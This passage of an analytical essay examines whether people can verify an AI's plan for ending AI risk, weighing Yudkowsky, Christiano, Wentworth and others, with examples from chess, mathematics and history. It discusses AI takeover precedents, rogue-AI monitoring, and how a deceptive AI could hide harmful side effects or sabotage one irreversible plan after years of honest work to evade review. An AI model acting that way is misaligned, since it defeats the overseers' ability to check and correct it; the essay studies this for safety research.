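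Another commenter tried to spell out the disagreement. On the strongest reading of Yudkowsky's reply, any practical route to a pivotal outcome includes a step that mainstream politics won't consider, however many people share the work. Someone else pointed out that the pulse devices would probably need explosives, and asked whether a system in the United States would fire a missile into China or Russia if the suspected AI was there.

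The charge is fair about the immune system, and Critch offers no other example. He did ask readers to assume that the system would work, because he wanted to discuss how people might bring such an outcome about. But how easily a job can be shared out depends on the job. One commenter complained that nobody had described a process as concretely as Yudkowsky had described his act. That is less true now, because several people have since drafted agreements for an international halt. How drastic a step is also depends on who takes it. A state that closes a data centre on its own territory under its own law is using force, but of a kind that most people already accept.

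Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, was glad that Critch had raised the idea of pivotal processes, but objected to making pivotal acts a taboo subject. He argued that anyone who thinks there is even a 10% chance that humanity will need such an act should want people to think about it carefully beforehand. His preferred example, which is gentler than burning GPUs, is to have thousands of fast-running copies of the best human thinkers monitor AI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happens.

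Bensinger also thinks that adding steps and participants to a process can hide the part of a plan that is supposed to save the world, which makes flaws harder to spot. The additions also take time. He expects an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first group learning how to build one, unless something pivotal happens first, and he expects careful groups to be slower than careless ones. He compares the extra caution to the US drug regulator's ban on Covid tests early in the pandemic. The ban reduced the risk that a bad test would harm someone, but in his view the lack of tests did much more harm.

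Bensinger estimated that if anything saves the future, there is about a 2–5% chance that it will be a pivotal process. The commenter who argued with him longest gave a similar figure for acts planned as pivotal. They attributed their disagreement to different expectations about whether AI will improve smoothly or in jumps, and to different estimates of how likely doom is by default. In explaining it, they hardly mentioned whether people can check a plan, although Bensinger's complaint about hidden flaws suggests that they should have.

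### When checked steps make a checked plan

A set of harmless steps can have a harmful result. Dividing a plan into steps simple enough for somebody to understand may therefore make each step easier to check without showing that the whole plan is safe.

The checks do add up in some cases. Suppose a treaty allows one million AI chips worldwide, with at most 10,000 at each of 100 sites. If inspectors confirm that each site is within its limit, and someone else confirms that there are no other sites, the total can't be more than a million, even if each inspector has seen only one site. This works because the worldwide limit is the sum of the site limits. Formal proofs work in a similar way, because a chain of valid steps is always a valid proof. But counting chips can't show that a million is few enough to be safe.

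Critch's immune system is a harder case. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, an engineer describes a possible design for a secure system that detects rogue AI. Computers inspect internet traffic, and each can send only encrypted alerts in a fixed format to a central supervisor, which has no connection to the outside network. Engineers test that every possible alert is safe to receive. Each computer also sends the supervisor a signal 100 times a second, so that an attacker can't switch one off unnoticed. A person reviews each alert before anyone acts on it.

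Competent engineers could check every one of these parts, but not the program that decides whether traffic comes from a rogue AI. The engineer doubts that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any definite behaviour. A rogue AI could defeat the system without breaking into it, because the program might fail to recognise it. Another commenter adds that the program would need regular updates to keep up with new kinds of AI, and that each update would give an attacker a new way in. So a reviewer could approve the encryption, the alerts and the supervisor and still not know whether the system would work.

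The steps can also interact. Suppose each country checks that its own pulse devices fire only on a signal from the detection network, and a separate team checks that outsiders can't send false signals. Both checks might be sound, but whoever controls the network can still use the devices to shut down computers all over the world. Neither check covers that danger, because it arises only once the parts are connected.

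Kosoy doubts that this kind of division works for general reasoning. A reader can check a formal proof one line at a time because the rules are fixed in advance. A long informal argument may introduce new concepts that nobody can learn from a small piece of it. If she is right, an AI's plan for the world would be much harder to divide than a proof.

The number of steps matters too, but its effect depends on whether they must all work. If a plan has 100 steps that must all work, and the checkers can be 99% sure of each, the chance that every step works is only about 37% (assuming that the errors are independent). Bensinger's complaint about extra steps applies to plans like that. But if the steps are separate layers of defence, and any one of them can stop a disaster, adding more makes the plan safer. Christiano's three mechanisms look more like layers, whereas the immune system looks more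 like a plan whose steps must all work, since a perfect pulse device is useless if the detector misses its target.

A process that takes several years has an advantage over a single act because people can see how each step turns out before they take the next. They don't have to predict everything in advance, which helps if mistakes show up early enough to undo. This gives less protection against a deceptive planner, who could make every early step go perfectly and put the flaw in the last one.

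## Whether large effects need complicated plans

According to premise 2, a plan strong enough to end the acute risk period is either too complicated for people to follow or rests on facts they don't know. This is true only if very large effects require great length, many contingencies or unknown facts. The premise sounds plausible because a plan that changes the whole world seems like it should be enormous, but this confuses the size of a plan's effect with the plan's length. It is also easy to confuse the size of the effect with how many contingencies the plan must cover, how far it depends on unknown facts, or how hard it is to discover. Difficulty of discovery doesn't support the premise, since a plan that was hard to discover may still be easy to follow.

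### Large effects from short plans

In 1796 Edward Jenner, an English doctor, scratched matter from a cowpox sore into a boy's arm and found that this protected the boy from smallpox. The disease had been killing people for thousands of years, so the method was hard to discover, but one sentence is enough to describe it. Few human actions have had a larger effect. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century, and nobody has caught it since 1978. The campaign that eradicated it took many years and involved many countries, but the vaccinators mostly repeated the same few steps.

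Vaccination did depend on facts about viruses and the immune system, which Jenner knew nothing about. He tested it by exposing a boy he had vaccinated to smallpox. A small trial can make up for a missing theory, but not if people can carry out the plan only once.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives an example from machine learning of a simple improvement that researchers took decades to find and adopt. During that time, most neural networks used sigmoids, S-shaped functions that pass training signals poorly through many layers. The ReLU, max(x, 0), works much better. It keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, which a schoolchild could understand.

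Plans can also be complicated without having a large effect. The instructions for a model ship may have hundreds of steps, and a home insurance policy may provide for hundreds of contingencies, but neither has much effect outside the household.

### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky's example of a plan that relies on facts its readers don't know is the design of an air conditioner, shown to people in the thirteenth century. Even if the design were correct, they couldn't tell from it why the air comes out cold. This plan also has a small effect, since it only cools a room.

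An air conditioner pumps a fluid round a closed loop. A compressor squeezes the fluid while it is a gas, which makes it hot. The gas then loses heat to the outside air through a coil of pipe and turns into a liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow valve into a second, indoor coil, where the pressure is much lower. It boils there, which takes heat from the room.

This design is short, with only four main parts, and a medieval metalworker could trace every pipe in it. The problem is that the metalworker doesn't know that squeezing a gas heats it, or that a liquid boils at a lower temperature when the pressure drops.

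Yudkowsky argues that people can't safely confine a powerful AI that talks to them. People understand their own minds poorly, as optical illusions and hypnosis suggest, so an AI could exploit regularities in human thought that nobody knows about. He grants that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at tic-tac-toe, where nothing is hidden. His argument applies to any plan that works through persuasion or politics, even if the plan is written in plain English.

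Teaching the missing physics would restore part of the check. The metalworker could feel a pump grow warm as it squeezes air and alcohol cool the skin as it dries. The teacher would have to bring a vacuum pump to show water boiling at room temperature. A good pupil could probably understand the loop within a few weeks, although nobody built a working machine of this kind until the 1830s. Yudkowsky's metaphor of a textbook from the future suggests that people can learn much faster than they can discover, so there could be time for some lessons even in the short period he expects the first developers to have.

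How easily people can learn enough to check a plan depends on what knowledge they lack. A few general principles are quick to teach. But if a plan relies on the behaviour of ten thousand particular proteins, there may be no principle that covers them all, and a laboratory would have to test them one by one.

Understanding how a design achieves its purpose also doesn't reveal its side effects. From about 1930, manufacturers filled refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons, which seemed ideal because they don't burn and aren't very poisonous. The engineers understood how the refrigerators worked. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Nobody had hidden this danger from the engineers, who hadn't known to ask about it. A deceptive AI could accurately explain to its reviewers how a plan works and deliberately leave out its harmful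 side effects.

### Opponents who adapt

Unlike air that is being cooled, AI developers would resist a plan to stop them. They could go to court, move their data centres abroad, hide their chips or lobby to change the law, and they could switch tactics when one failed. This is the best reason to think that a strong enough plan must be complicated.

Suppose a plan has 20 moves, and opponents can reply to each in 5 ways. There are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences. A person who checked one every second would need about three million years. A computer that checked a billion a second would finish in just over a day, but with another ten moves it would need nearly 30,000 years. These figures assume that somebody can list the five replies. Real opponents can do things that nobody thought of, and an AI that searches further than its reviewers may have planned for replies they never considered.

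A plan avoids this count if it works whatever the opponents do. Chess gives a precise example. A king and a rook can always force checkmate against a lone king, unless White starts by losing the rook or stalemating Black. Janičić, Marić and Maliković (2018), in *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains*, set out seven rules for doing it, and White plays the first rule that applies:

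1. Give checkmate if possible.
2. Otherwise, make a move that leads to checkmate on the next one.
3. Otherwise, use the rook to shrink the rectangle in which it confines the black king.
4. Otherwise, bring the white king closer to help.
5. Otherwise, make a waiting move with the white king that keeps the rectangle the same size.
6. Otherwise, move the rook next to the white king.
7. Otherwise, move the rook to a safe place on the edge.

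Most of the rules have extra conditions, such as not leaving the rook where Black can capture it. Using a computer, the three researchers proved that White always wins in at most 33 moves. If Black had three replies each time, there would be nearly two quadrillion possible games of that length. But different games pass through the same positions, and there are only 175,168 with White to move, so a program can check each position once instead of checking every game. The researchers also proved that the strategy wins on any square board at least four squares wide. That proof couldn't list every position, because there are infinitely many boards.

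The strategy works mainly because the rectangle keeps shrinking, so Black has less and less room wherever the king runs. But it also depends on details such as the last rule, under which the rook must usually end up more than two squares from the black king. If the rule allowed exactly two squares, the king could keep approaching and chasing the rook away, and the game might never end. A reader could easily overlook a mistake like that in a short, sensible-looking plan, which is a good reason to want a proof as well.

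The rules are also slower than perfect play, which never needs more than 16 moves. Similarly, an AI might be able to offer people a plan they can follow if they accept a slower one. Whether they have time for it depends on how close their rivals are.

The nearest equivalent to checkmate in AI policy is limiting something every opponent needs, such as chips. A developer that can't get chips can't train a large model, whatever its other resources. But it might smuggle chips or invent a method that needs fewer of them, whereas the rules of chess leave no way out of checkmate.

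### Wins that nobody can explain

Chess also has plans that no person can follow but a program can confirm. An endgame table lists every position with a particular set of pieces and gives the result with best play. ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play* explains how a program builds the table backwards. The program marks the checkmates, then the positions from which the attacker can reach one in a single move, then the positions where every move by the defender leads to a marked position, and so on.

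The longest forced win in chess takes 115 moves with five pieces on the board, counting the kings, 262 with six, and 549 with seven. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives a longest win of 584 moves among eight-piece endings without pawns, counting only until checkmate or a capture that leaves a simpler won position. Computer scientists at the University of Alberta (2024) describe the strategy in such tables as "far beyond human understanding". There are exceptions. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* recounts how the young Peter Leko, later a challenger for the world championship, spent a night working out how to win one of these endings and then beat the computer with his method.

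Anyone who knows the rules can check a single entry in a table. If an entry gives White a win in 300 moves, White must have a move after which every reply by Black leads to a win in 299 or fewer. The checker looks only one move ahead for each side. If a program finds that every entry passes this test, the wins are real, even though nobody can explain what White is doing for most of the game. The plan passes this guarantee check but fails any tracing check that asks what each move is for.

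The program can be wrong. *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations*, by Hurd and Haworth, describes a bug that corrupted seven four-piece tables, 35 five-piece tables and many six-piece ones before a user noticed. The checking program for another widely used set of tables shares 80% of its code with the program that generates them, so one mistake could affect both. Hurd and Haworth also describe a safer method, which states the laws of chess (without pawns or castling) in about 60 formal definitions and uses a theorem prover to confirm that every entry in the four-piece tables follows from them. They point out that such proofs can't apply directly to the real world, because somebody still has to make sure that the definitions match the game people play.

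Exhaustive checking also quickly becomes impractical. According to *Op1*, from the free chess website Lichess, there are about 420 trillion legal positions with seven pieces and about 90 times as many with eight. Lichess has put a small part of the eight-piece table online, but a complete one isn't expected. If one extra piece adds this much work in a game with fixed rules, nobody will make such a table for world politics. People could confirm a plan on that scale only if it had something like the shrinking rectangle.

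### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

History seems to offer simple plans that worked against human opponents. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, discusses three in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He argues that an AI might take over the world without overwhelming superiority, because small European forces conquered large regions with only a modest lead in technology and cunning. Their plans are short enough to test premise 2, though he wasn't asking whether anybody could have checked them.

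Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He allied himself with peoples who resented Aztec rule and took control of the emperor. Francisco Pizarro did much the same to the Inca empire from 1532, starting with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king plan to seize key ports around the Indian Ocean so that nobody else could trade there, and had largely carried out the plan by 1513.

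These plans were easy to state, but their results were hard to predict. Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he arrived. He had to leave the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and returned to find the city in revolt. He escaped with heavy losses and came back with an army that may have included 200,000 native warriors. Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes this kind of conquest as largely diplomatic, since each victory brings new allies for the next battle. A reviewer in 1519 could have understood that idea and still had no way of knowing whether it would work. The Manhattan Project might show how well an overseer can judge a plan, but Cortés's case can't, because he sailed against his governor's wishes.

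Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's original post, objected that disease was the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that the Aztecs and Incas would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards after losing 90% of their people. Barnett thought that an empire with such losses had practically ceased to exist, and that Afonso had mostly taken trading ports. Kokotajlo then added the caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

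Historians also disagree about why the Spanish conquests succeeded, according to *The Conquest of the Mainland*, a set of University of Warwick lecture notes. Smallpox devastated Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the new emperor, but the city still held out, and the disease must have affected Cortés's native allies too. Spanish technology had its limits. Cortés had only 13 muskets, and his men soon swapped their steel armour for cotton. Capturing a ruler was unusually effective because the Aztec and Inca empires were both highly centralised.

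In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall (2023) denies that a few Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. Native allies vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, and native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played a secondary part. A New York Journal of Books review of *Empires of the Weak*, a book on European expansion, reports the argument that Europeans such as the Portuguese dominated the seas partly because local powers weren't very interested in the sea.

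If these historians are right, the plans could be simple because much of their success came from things outside them. The native allies had their own plans, and nobody planned the smallpox epidemic, though its effect was vast. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* calls it unlikely that the disease came on Cortés's ships, and the Warwick notes trace it to the army he brought back to Tenochtitlan after defeating the force sent to arrest him.

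Pizarro's capture of the Inca emperor Atahualpa also shows that a plan's simplicity does little to help others judge it when the planner is lying. The plan had hardly more than one step. Pizarro promised that he came in peace, then ambushed the emperor when they met. Commenters on Kokotajlo's talk disagreed about why Atahualpa misjudged it. One suggested that the Incas couldn't conceive of kidnapping an emperor at a parley. Another replied that they understood deception well enough, but that the Spaniards had far more experience of first meetings with strangers.

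### When premise 2 holds

Premise 2 isn't true of large effects in general, but it is true of a plan that meets either of two conditions.

- The plan relies on facts that its reviewers can neither learn nor test separately before they have to decide. The list of DNA sequences for building a microscopic factory probably meets this condition.
- The plan needs a different response to each thing its opponents might do, and nothing in it limits the outcome whatever they do. A scheme for outwitting a dozen governments and AI companies over several years would meet this one.

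The second condition is harder to meet if reviewers care only about safety. They then have to show only that no branch of the plan causes a catastrophe, even if some branches fail. If a treaty to limit AI chips collapsed, for instance, the world might return to roughly the risk it faced before. But an AI with permission to disable other people's computers could do far more harm if its plan went wrong.

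The size of the effect still matters, because a plan that affects more people will usually provoke more opponents and depend on more facts. Also, if a short plan using only known facts could end the acute risk period, and nobody powerful objected to it, somebody would probably have carried it out by now. The remaining plans must therefore be difficult in some way, but the difficulty may be that too few people are willing to carry them out, and a plan like that could be easy to read.

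## Whether people could have carried out unaided any plan they can check

According to premise 3, if people can check a plan, they could have devised it and carried it out without the AI. This is true only if the ability to check a plan always comes with the ability to devise it and carry it out.

In everyday life, people can often check things they couldn't do unaided. Anyone can turn a safe's dial and test a combination by trying the handle, but finding the right combination may take a million attempts. A music critic reading the score of a sonata can hear every wrong note in a performance without being able to play the piece. Defenders of premise 3 therefore have to explain why plans for ending the acute risk period are different.

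### Factoring and the class NP

For decades, computer scientists have studied the gap between finding an answer and checking it. Suppose somebody asks for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to make 9,577. The obvious method is to divide 9,577 by each prime number in turn. This takes eighteen divisions, because the first prime that goes into it is the eighteenth, 61. The answer is 61 × 157, and checking it takes one multiplication.

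The gap between finding factors and checking them widens quickly as the numbers grow. If the number to be factored gets two digits longer, the multiplication needs only a little more work, but the search may need nearly ten times as many divisions. Cleverer methods exist, but no published one would let today's computers factor a well-chosen 600-digit number within a lifetime, while a laptop can multiply the two factors in a tiny fraction of a second.

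*NP* is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. More exactly, a type of yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For example, 61 is a certificate for the question "Does 9,577 have a factor between 2 and 100?" The class *P* contains the types of yes-or-no question that a computer can answer within the same kind of limit without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, because anyone who can work out an answer can check somebody else's by working it out again. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are outside P.

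Premise 3 resembles the claim that P equals NP, since both imply that people can find whatever they can check. The resemblance is loose, because P and NP are about how the work grows as questions get longer, and a plan for the world isn't part of a series of ever longer questions. But the resemblance still puts the burden of proof on the premise's defenders.

### Christiano and Wentworth

Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls the claim that people couldn't verify an AI's pivotal act probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience, checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. When a reader asked for examples from different fields, he gave several:

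- Computer scientists can recognise a good paper more easily than they can write one, even when its ideas aren't yet formal. In machine learning they may also need to see the code or an independent replication.
- A reviewer can tell whether a programmer has done a good job, given a chance to use the program, clear explanations and good tests.
- Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains what they observe far more easily than they could have thought of it.
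- A buyer can run experiments on a new chip or a quantum computer to find out whether it works.

He thinks the same is true of philosophy and of ideas for aligning AI, but admits that the evidence there is less objective.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people get this impression from problems that are checkable to begin with. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would show that checking is easier than finding *among those problems*, which he calls "rather a less impressive claim".

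His counterexample is a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, since one that prints "hello" and stops will do. But no general procedure can correctly determine whether every program halts. For example, a program might search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. To know whether this program halts, a checker would have to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in number theory, is true.

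Christiano replied that a checker can refuse cases that are hard to check. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and somebody brings one of 6.0000001 inches, he can't measure it precisely enough, but he can ask for a taller pile. He would likewise send back an obscure program. Another commenter thought the programmer should have to supply a proof that the program halts, and that the checker should reject any proof that was too hard to follow. Websites already do something similar. Raw HTML is hard to check for harmful code, so most sites make their users write in a simpler notation that can't do much damage.

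Sending a plan back to be simplified takes time, and it helps only if an acceptable version exists. There is always a simpler program that halts, but nobody knows whether there is always a simpler plan that would end the acute risk period. Yudkowsky thinks any plan simple enough to pass review would be too weak to do so.

However, Wentworth's example doesn't support premise 3, which says that people can make everything they can check. It shows only that people can make some things they can't check. He agrees with Christiano that problems in NP are easier to check than to solve, but they disagree about how many important problems are like that. If Wentworth is right, premise 3 is still false, but people may rarely benefit from being able to check plans they couldn't have made, because most of what an AI offers them will be uncheckable.

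### Knowing what to look for

In reply to Christiano's examples, Wentworth also argued that most of the difficulty in many fields is knowing which questions to ask. Someone who has never programmed can see that a program runs, but won't think to ask whether another programmer could understand the code or change it later. That makes it hard for outsiders to recognise an expert, let alone check the expert's work.

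In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he extends this to his keyboard, his refrigerator and most of the other things in his house. He expects that if he researched any of them thoroughly, he would usually find a defect he would gladly have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for it when he bought the product, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. He expects similar results for people who delegate safety research to AI.

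One critic answered that he doesn't much care about hidden defects in his refrigerator unless building a better one would be easier than noticing them. Another pointed out that he can tell a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. These are good replies if the question is whether people can benefit from things they couldn't have made, but they don't answer Wentworth's worry about AI. A person can live with a keyboard that makes their wrists ache, but with AI, he worries, a single overlooked property could be enough to kill everyone.

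With a formal specification, the checker would no longer have to rely on noticing things, but Wentworth thinks that writing one for a piece of code usually takes at least as much work as writing the code. If a contractor sends back a large piece of code, the customer could use formal verification to show that it does the right thing, but would first have to write down exactly what the right thing is. For some tasks, Wentworth thinks he couldn't write a specification at all. If an AI gave him a proof that a certain refrigerator was the best one for him by his own long-term values, he wouldn't know whether the proof made correct assumptions about those values.

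He concludes that most real-world problems lie outside NP. One commenter objected that this confuses two kinds of difficulty. Some mathematical problems are outside NP (as far as anyone knows) because checking an answer would take too much computing, whereas choosing a refrigerator isn't yet a computational problem because nobody has stated it exactly. The objection seems right, and it means complexity theory can't settle the argument for either side.

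### Work that is meant to deceive

Christiano's examples mostly involve honest work, so they show little about how well people could check the work of somebody trying to fool them. Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and that hardly anybody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either.

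They had a similar exchange about fraud. Christiano observed that investigators often catch it with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth replied that this is true only because nobody expects them to catch all of it, or even most. Christiano accepted this, but said that people need only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat to delegate work to AI.

Whether imperfect review is enough depends on how many times the AI has to cheat. Suppose reviewers detect 30% of sabotaged work. If an AI sabotages ten separate jobs, the reviewers have a 97% chance of catching it at least once. But if it works honestly for years and then sabotages a single irreversible plan, they have a 70% chance of missing the flaw.

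Another commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* reversed the factoring example. Anyone can make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, but a large number of this kind is hard to recognise without being told the factors. Whoever made 9,577 could make checking easy by disclosing 61 and 157, or could withhold them. Christiano's software reviewer likewise depends on a programmer who explains the code and writes good tests, and a saboteur would do both misleadingly.

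Christiano's main answer to deception is to have other AI systems look for the flaws. Telling whether a program has a security hole is extremely hard, but confirming a correct report of one is quite easy. He had looked at some results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that a layperson could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out. He asked for examples of flaws that are hard to recognise even after they are pointed out. Wentworth thought that people would mostly fail to notice such examples, so not having seen any proved little. Christiano replied that the matter can be settled in software, because anyone who claims to have found a hole can demonstrate it by breaking in.

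People can't settle an argument about a plan for the world that way without carrying out the plan. They also need to know when the search for flaws is finished. Another reader asked what happens when the AI critics report that everything is fine. In NP, only "yes" answers are guaranteed to have certificates that can be checked quickly. The flaw itself is a certificate for "this plan has a flaw", but "this plan has no flaw" may have no certificate that people could check. A further commenter thought that recognising the first half of a strategy to take over the world might belong to an even harder class. A typical problem in that class is working out who can force a win in a game, because the checker has to consider every reply to each move, then every reply to those replies, and so on.

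### Kempe's proof

A subtle error can go unnoticed for years even when everybody is honest. In 1879 Alfred Bray Kempe announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before finding the error. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes how the proof worked.

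Kempe supposed that some map needed a fifth colour, and took the smallest such map. Every map has at least one country with five neighbours or fewer. Kempe removed that country, coloured the rest with four colours, which was possible because any smaller map needed at most four, and put the country back. If its neighbours used only three of the colours, he could give it the fourth. If they used all four, he swapped two colours along a chain of connected countries to free one for it.

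Kempe's method works for a country with four neighbours, but with five it sometimes needs two swaps. Each swap is sound by itself, but the first can alter the chain that the second depends on, and then two neighbouring countries end up with the same colour. Percy John Heawood noticed this flaw in 1890. The argument was short and nobody was hiding anything, yet readers who checked each swap separately could easily miss the interaction. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, follows several other proofs that mathematicians found flaws in and later corrected.

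Both sides can cite this history. The flaw in Kempe's proof went unnoticed for eleven years, longer than Yudkowsky expects anyone to have, but once Heawood had described it, other people could confirm it, much as Christiano would predict. Kempe's conclusion turned out to be correct, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer check 1,482 configurations of countries. But reviewers couldn't count on a plan to work if its reasoning was flawed.

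Appel and Haken's 1976 proof is also a rare case of a proof that was harder to check than to produce. According to *Question about theoretical physics*, a post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, someone who tried to verify all of it found many small mistakes in the diagrams and apparently never finished. A later team decided that proving the theorem again would be less painful. They used the same general strategy, though, so Appel and Haken had already done much of the work of finding a proof. The new proof, published in 1997, needed only 633 configurations, and mathematicians accepted it immediately.

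### The Jacobian conjecture

If premise 3 were true in general, nobody could check a result that people had tried and failed to find. Mathematics has long had counterexamples. In 1996 a computer program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* that the proof was half a page long, but its substitutions were so strange that nobody had found them in 60 years. AI produced much more striking cases in 2026.

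The clearest example is the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches or squeezes space around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at some point, the rule can be reversed near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another rule of the same kind reverses the first one everywhere. This would mean that two different inputs could never give the same output.

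In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that he had found with Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. He did so in a casual post on X, which became the headline of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. His rule turns three numbers x, y and z into three others:

- u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

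To confirm that this refutes the conjecture, a person has to make two calculations. One is to show that different inputs give the same output. For x = 0, y = 0, z = −1/4, nearly everything vanishes and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). For x = 1, y = −3/2, z = 13/2, the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then:

- u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- v = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

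The output is (−1/4, 0, 0) again, and a third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), gives it too. No rule can reverse this one, because nobody can tell from the output alone which input it came from.

The other calculation shows that the determinant never changes. The person works out how fast each of the three outputs changes with each of the three inputs, arranges the nine results in a square grid and takes the determinant. Where x, y and z are all zero, the rows of the grid are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the determinant is −2. To prove that it is −2 everywhere, the person has to keep x, y and z as letters and check that every term containing one of them cancels. This is tedious but routine for anyone who has taken a university course in calculus. The blog post *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of code for the check.

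Other people posted checks in Lean on the day of the announcement. A day later, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used a different proof checker, Isabelle, to confirm the counterexample in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They also proved that the conjecture is false in every number of dimensions above three, which only requires adding more numbers that the rule leaves unchanged.

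The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why a brute-force search was unlikely to find the counterexample. Each of the three outputs is a polynomial of degree at most seven, so the determinant could have terms of degree up to 18. For it to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must all be zero, but the outputs have only 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 in total. A random search would almost certainly fail. Many mathematicians had also been trying to prove the conjecture, which made them unlikely to stumble on an example that refutes it. Aragon's *One Tiny Map* describes 87 years of partial results, failed proofs and famous retractions.

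People checked the AI's rule before they understood it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen note in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation. They could explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the rule, but not the numbers in front of them. Tao rebuilt an equivalent rule from the multiplication of simpler polynomials. A typical cubic polynomial is the product of three linear ones, so it can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, which is why three inputs share an output. But he still had no completely satisfactory geometric reason for one step.

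Lean has also confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has yet followed all of it, so a defender of premise 3 could still limit the premise to checks in which a person follows every step. The Jacobian counterexample rules out that defense, at least in mathematics, because a student can follow every step of the calculation with a pencil, yet generations of professionals had failed to find the counterexample.

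People might eventually have made this discovery unaided, but the premise has to be about what they can do in the time available. People also contributed to the discovery. Ramos and colleagues report that the announcement credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. That doesn't support the premise either, because people knew the question for decades without finding the answer.

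### What a plan has that a theorem doesn't

Premise 3 is therefore false as a general claim, but a narrower version could still be true of plans for ending the acute risk period. Two differences between such plans and theorems give the narrower version some support.

A theorem has an exact statement. Everyone agreed on what would refute the Jacobian conjecture long before anyone had a candidate counterexample, so checkers knew when they had finished. Someone checking a plan also has to decide what to test. Wentworth gives an example of how hard this can be even after the outcome is known. A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product, which fails if any part is bad. The product launches and fails, but the worker who built the backup connector still doesn't know whether that part was good, and finding out would be a large project in itself.

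Unlike a theorem, a plan can also have opponents. A company that the plan is meant to stop can respond to it, whereas nobody can change a determinant of −2. Opposition can also limit who checks the plan. Dozens of people ran the code for the Riemann hypothesis because it was public. If a plan depends on surprise, its makers can show it to only a few trusted reviewers, and they lose the safety of having many independent checkers.

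Some researchers hope to narrow the gap by proving things about systems that act in the world. Even if they fail, the differences mainly show that plans are hard to check, not that people who managed to check one could have invented it. For example, a clever arrangement for sharing chips between rival countries might be obvious to every negotiator once an AI had suggested it.

### Plans that people don't carry out

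Premise 3 also implies that people who can check a plan can carry it out. But even people who could have written the plan themselves may lack the agreement, money or time to carry it out.

Fishing fleets that share a declining stock know they can save it by catching fewer fish for some years, and any marine biologist can explain why that would work. But each fleet does best if the others hold back while it carries on, so the fish may disappear even though everyone understands the plan.

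London's sewers are an example of a plan delayed by a lack of money. By 1856 the engineer Joseph Bazalgette had a design that would carry the city's waste well downstream instead of into the river at its centre. Officials argued for the next two years about where the sewers should end and who should pay. Then, in the hot summer of 1858, the Thames smelled so bad that members of Parliament could hardly work beside it. Within weeks they passed a law to fund the project, although nobody had discovered anything new about sewers in the meantime.

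Time matters most if AI is advancing quickly. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the world's important software contains a million security flaws and 1,000 engineers are available to fix them. If each repair takes ten hours to write, the engineers need about five years. If an AI writes the repairs and each takes an hour to check, they need about six months. An ordinary engineer could have written any of the repairs, but if dangerous AI is two years away, people can finish in time only with the AI's help. This is a counterexample to premise 3 that doesn't require superhuman insight, though it assumes that the engineers can spot a repair that secretly adds a new flaw.

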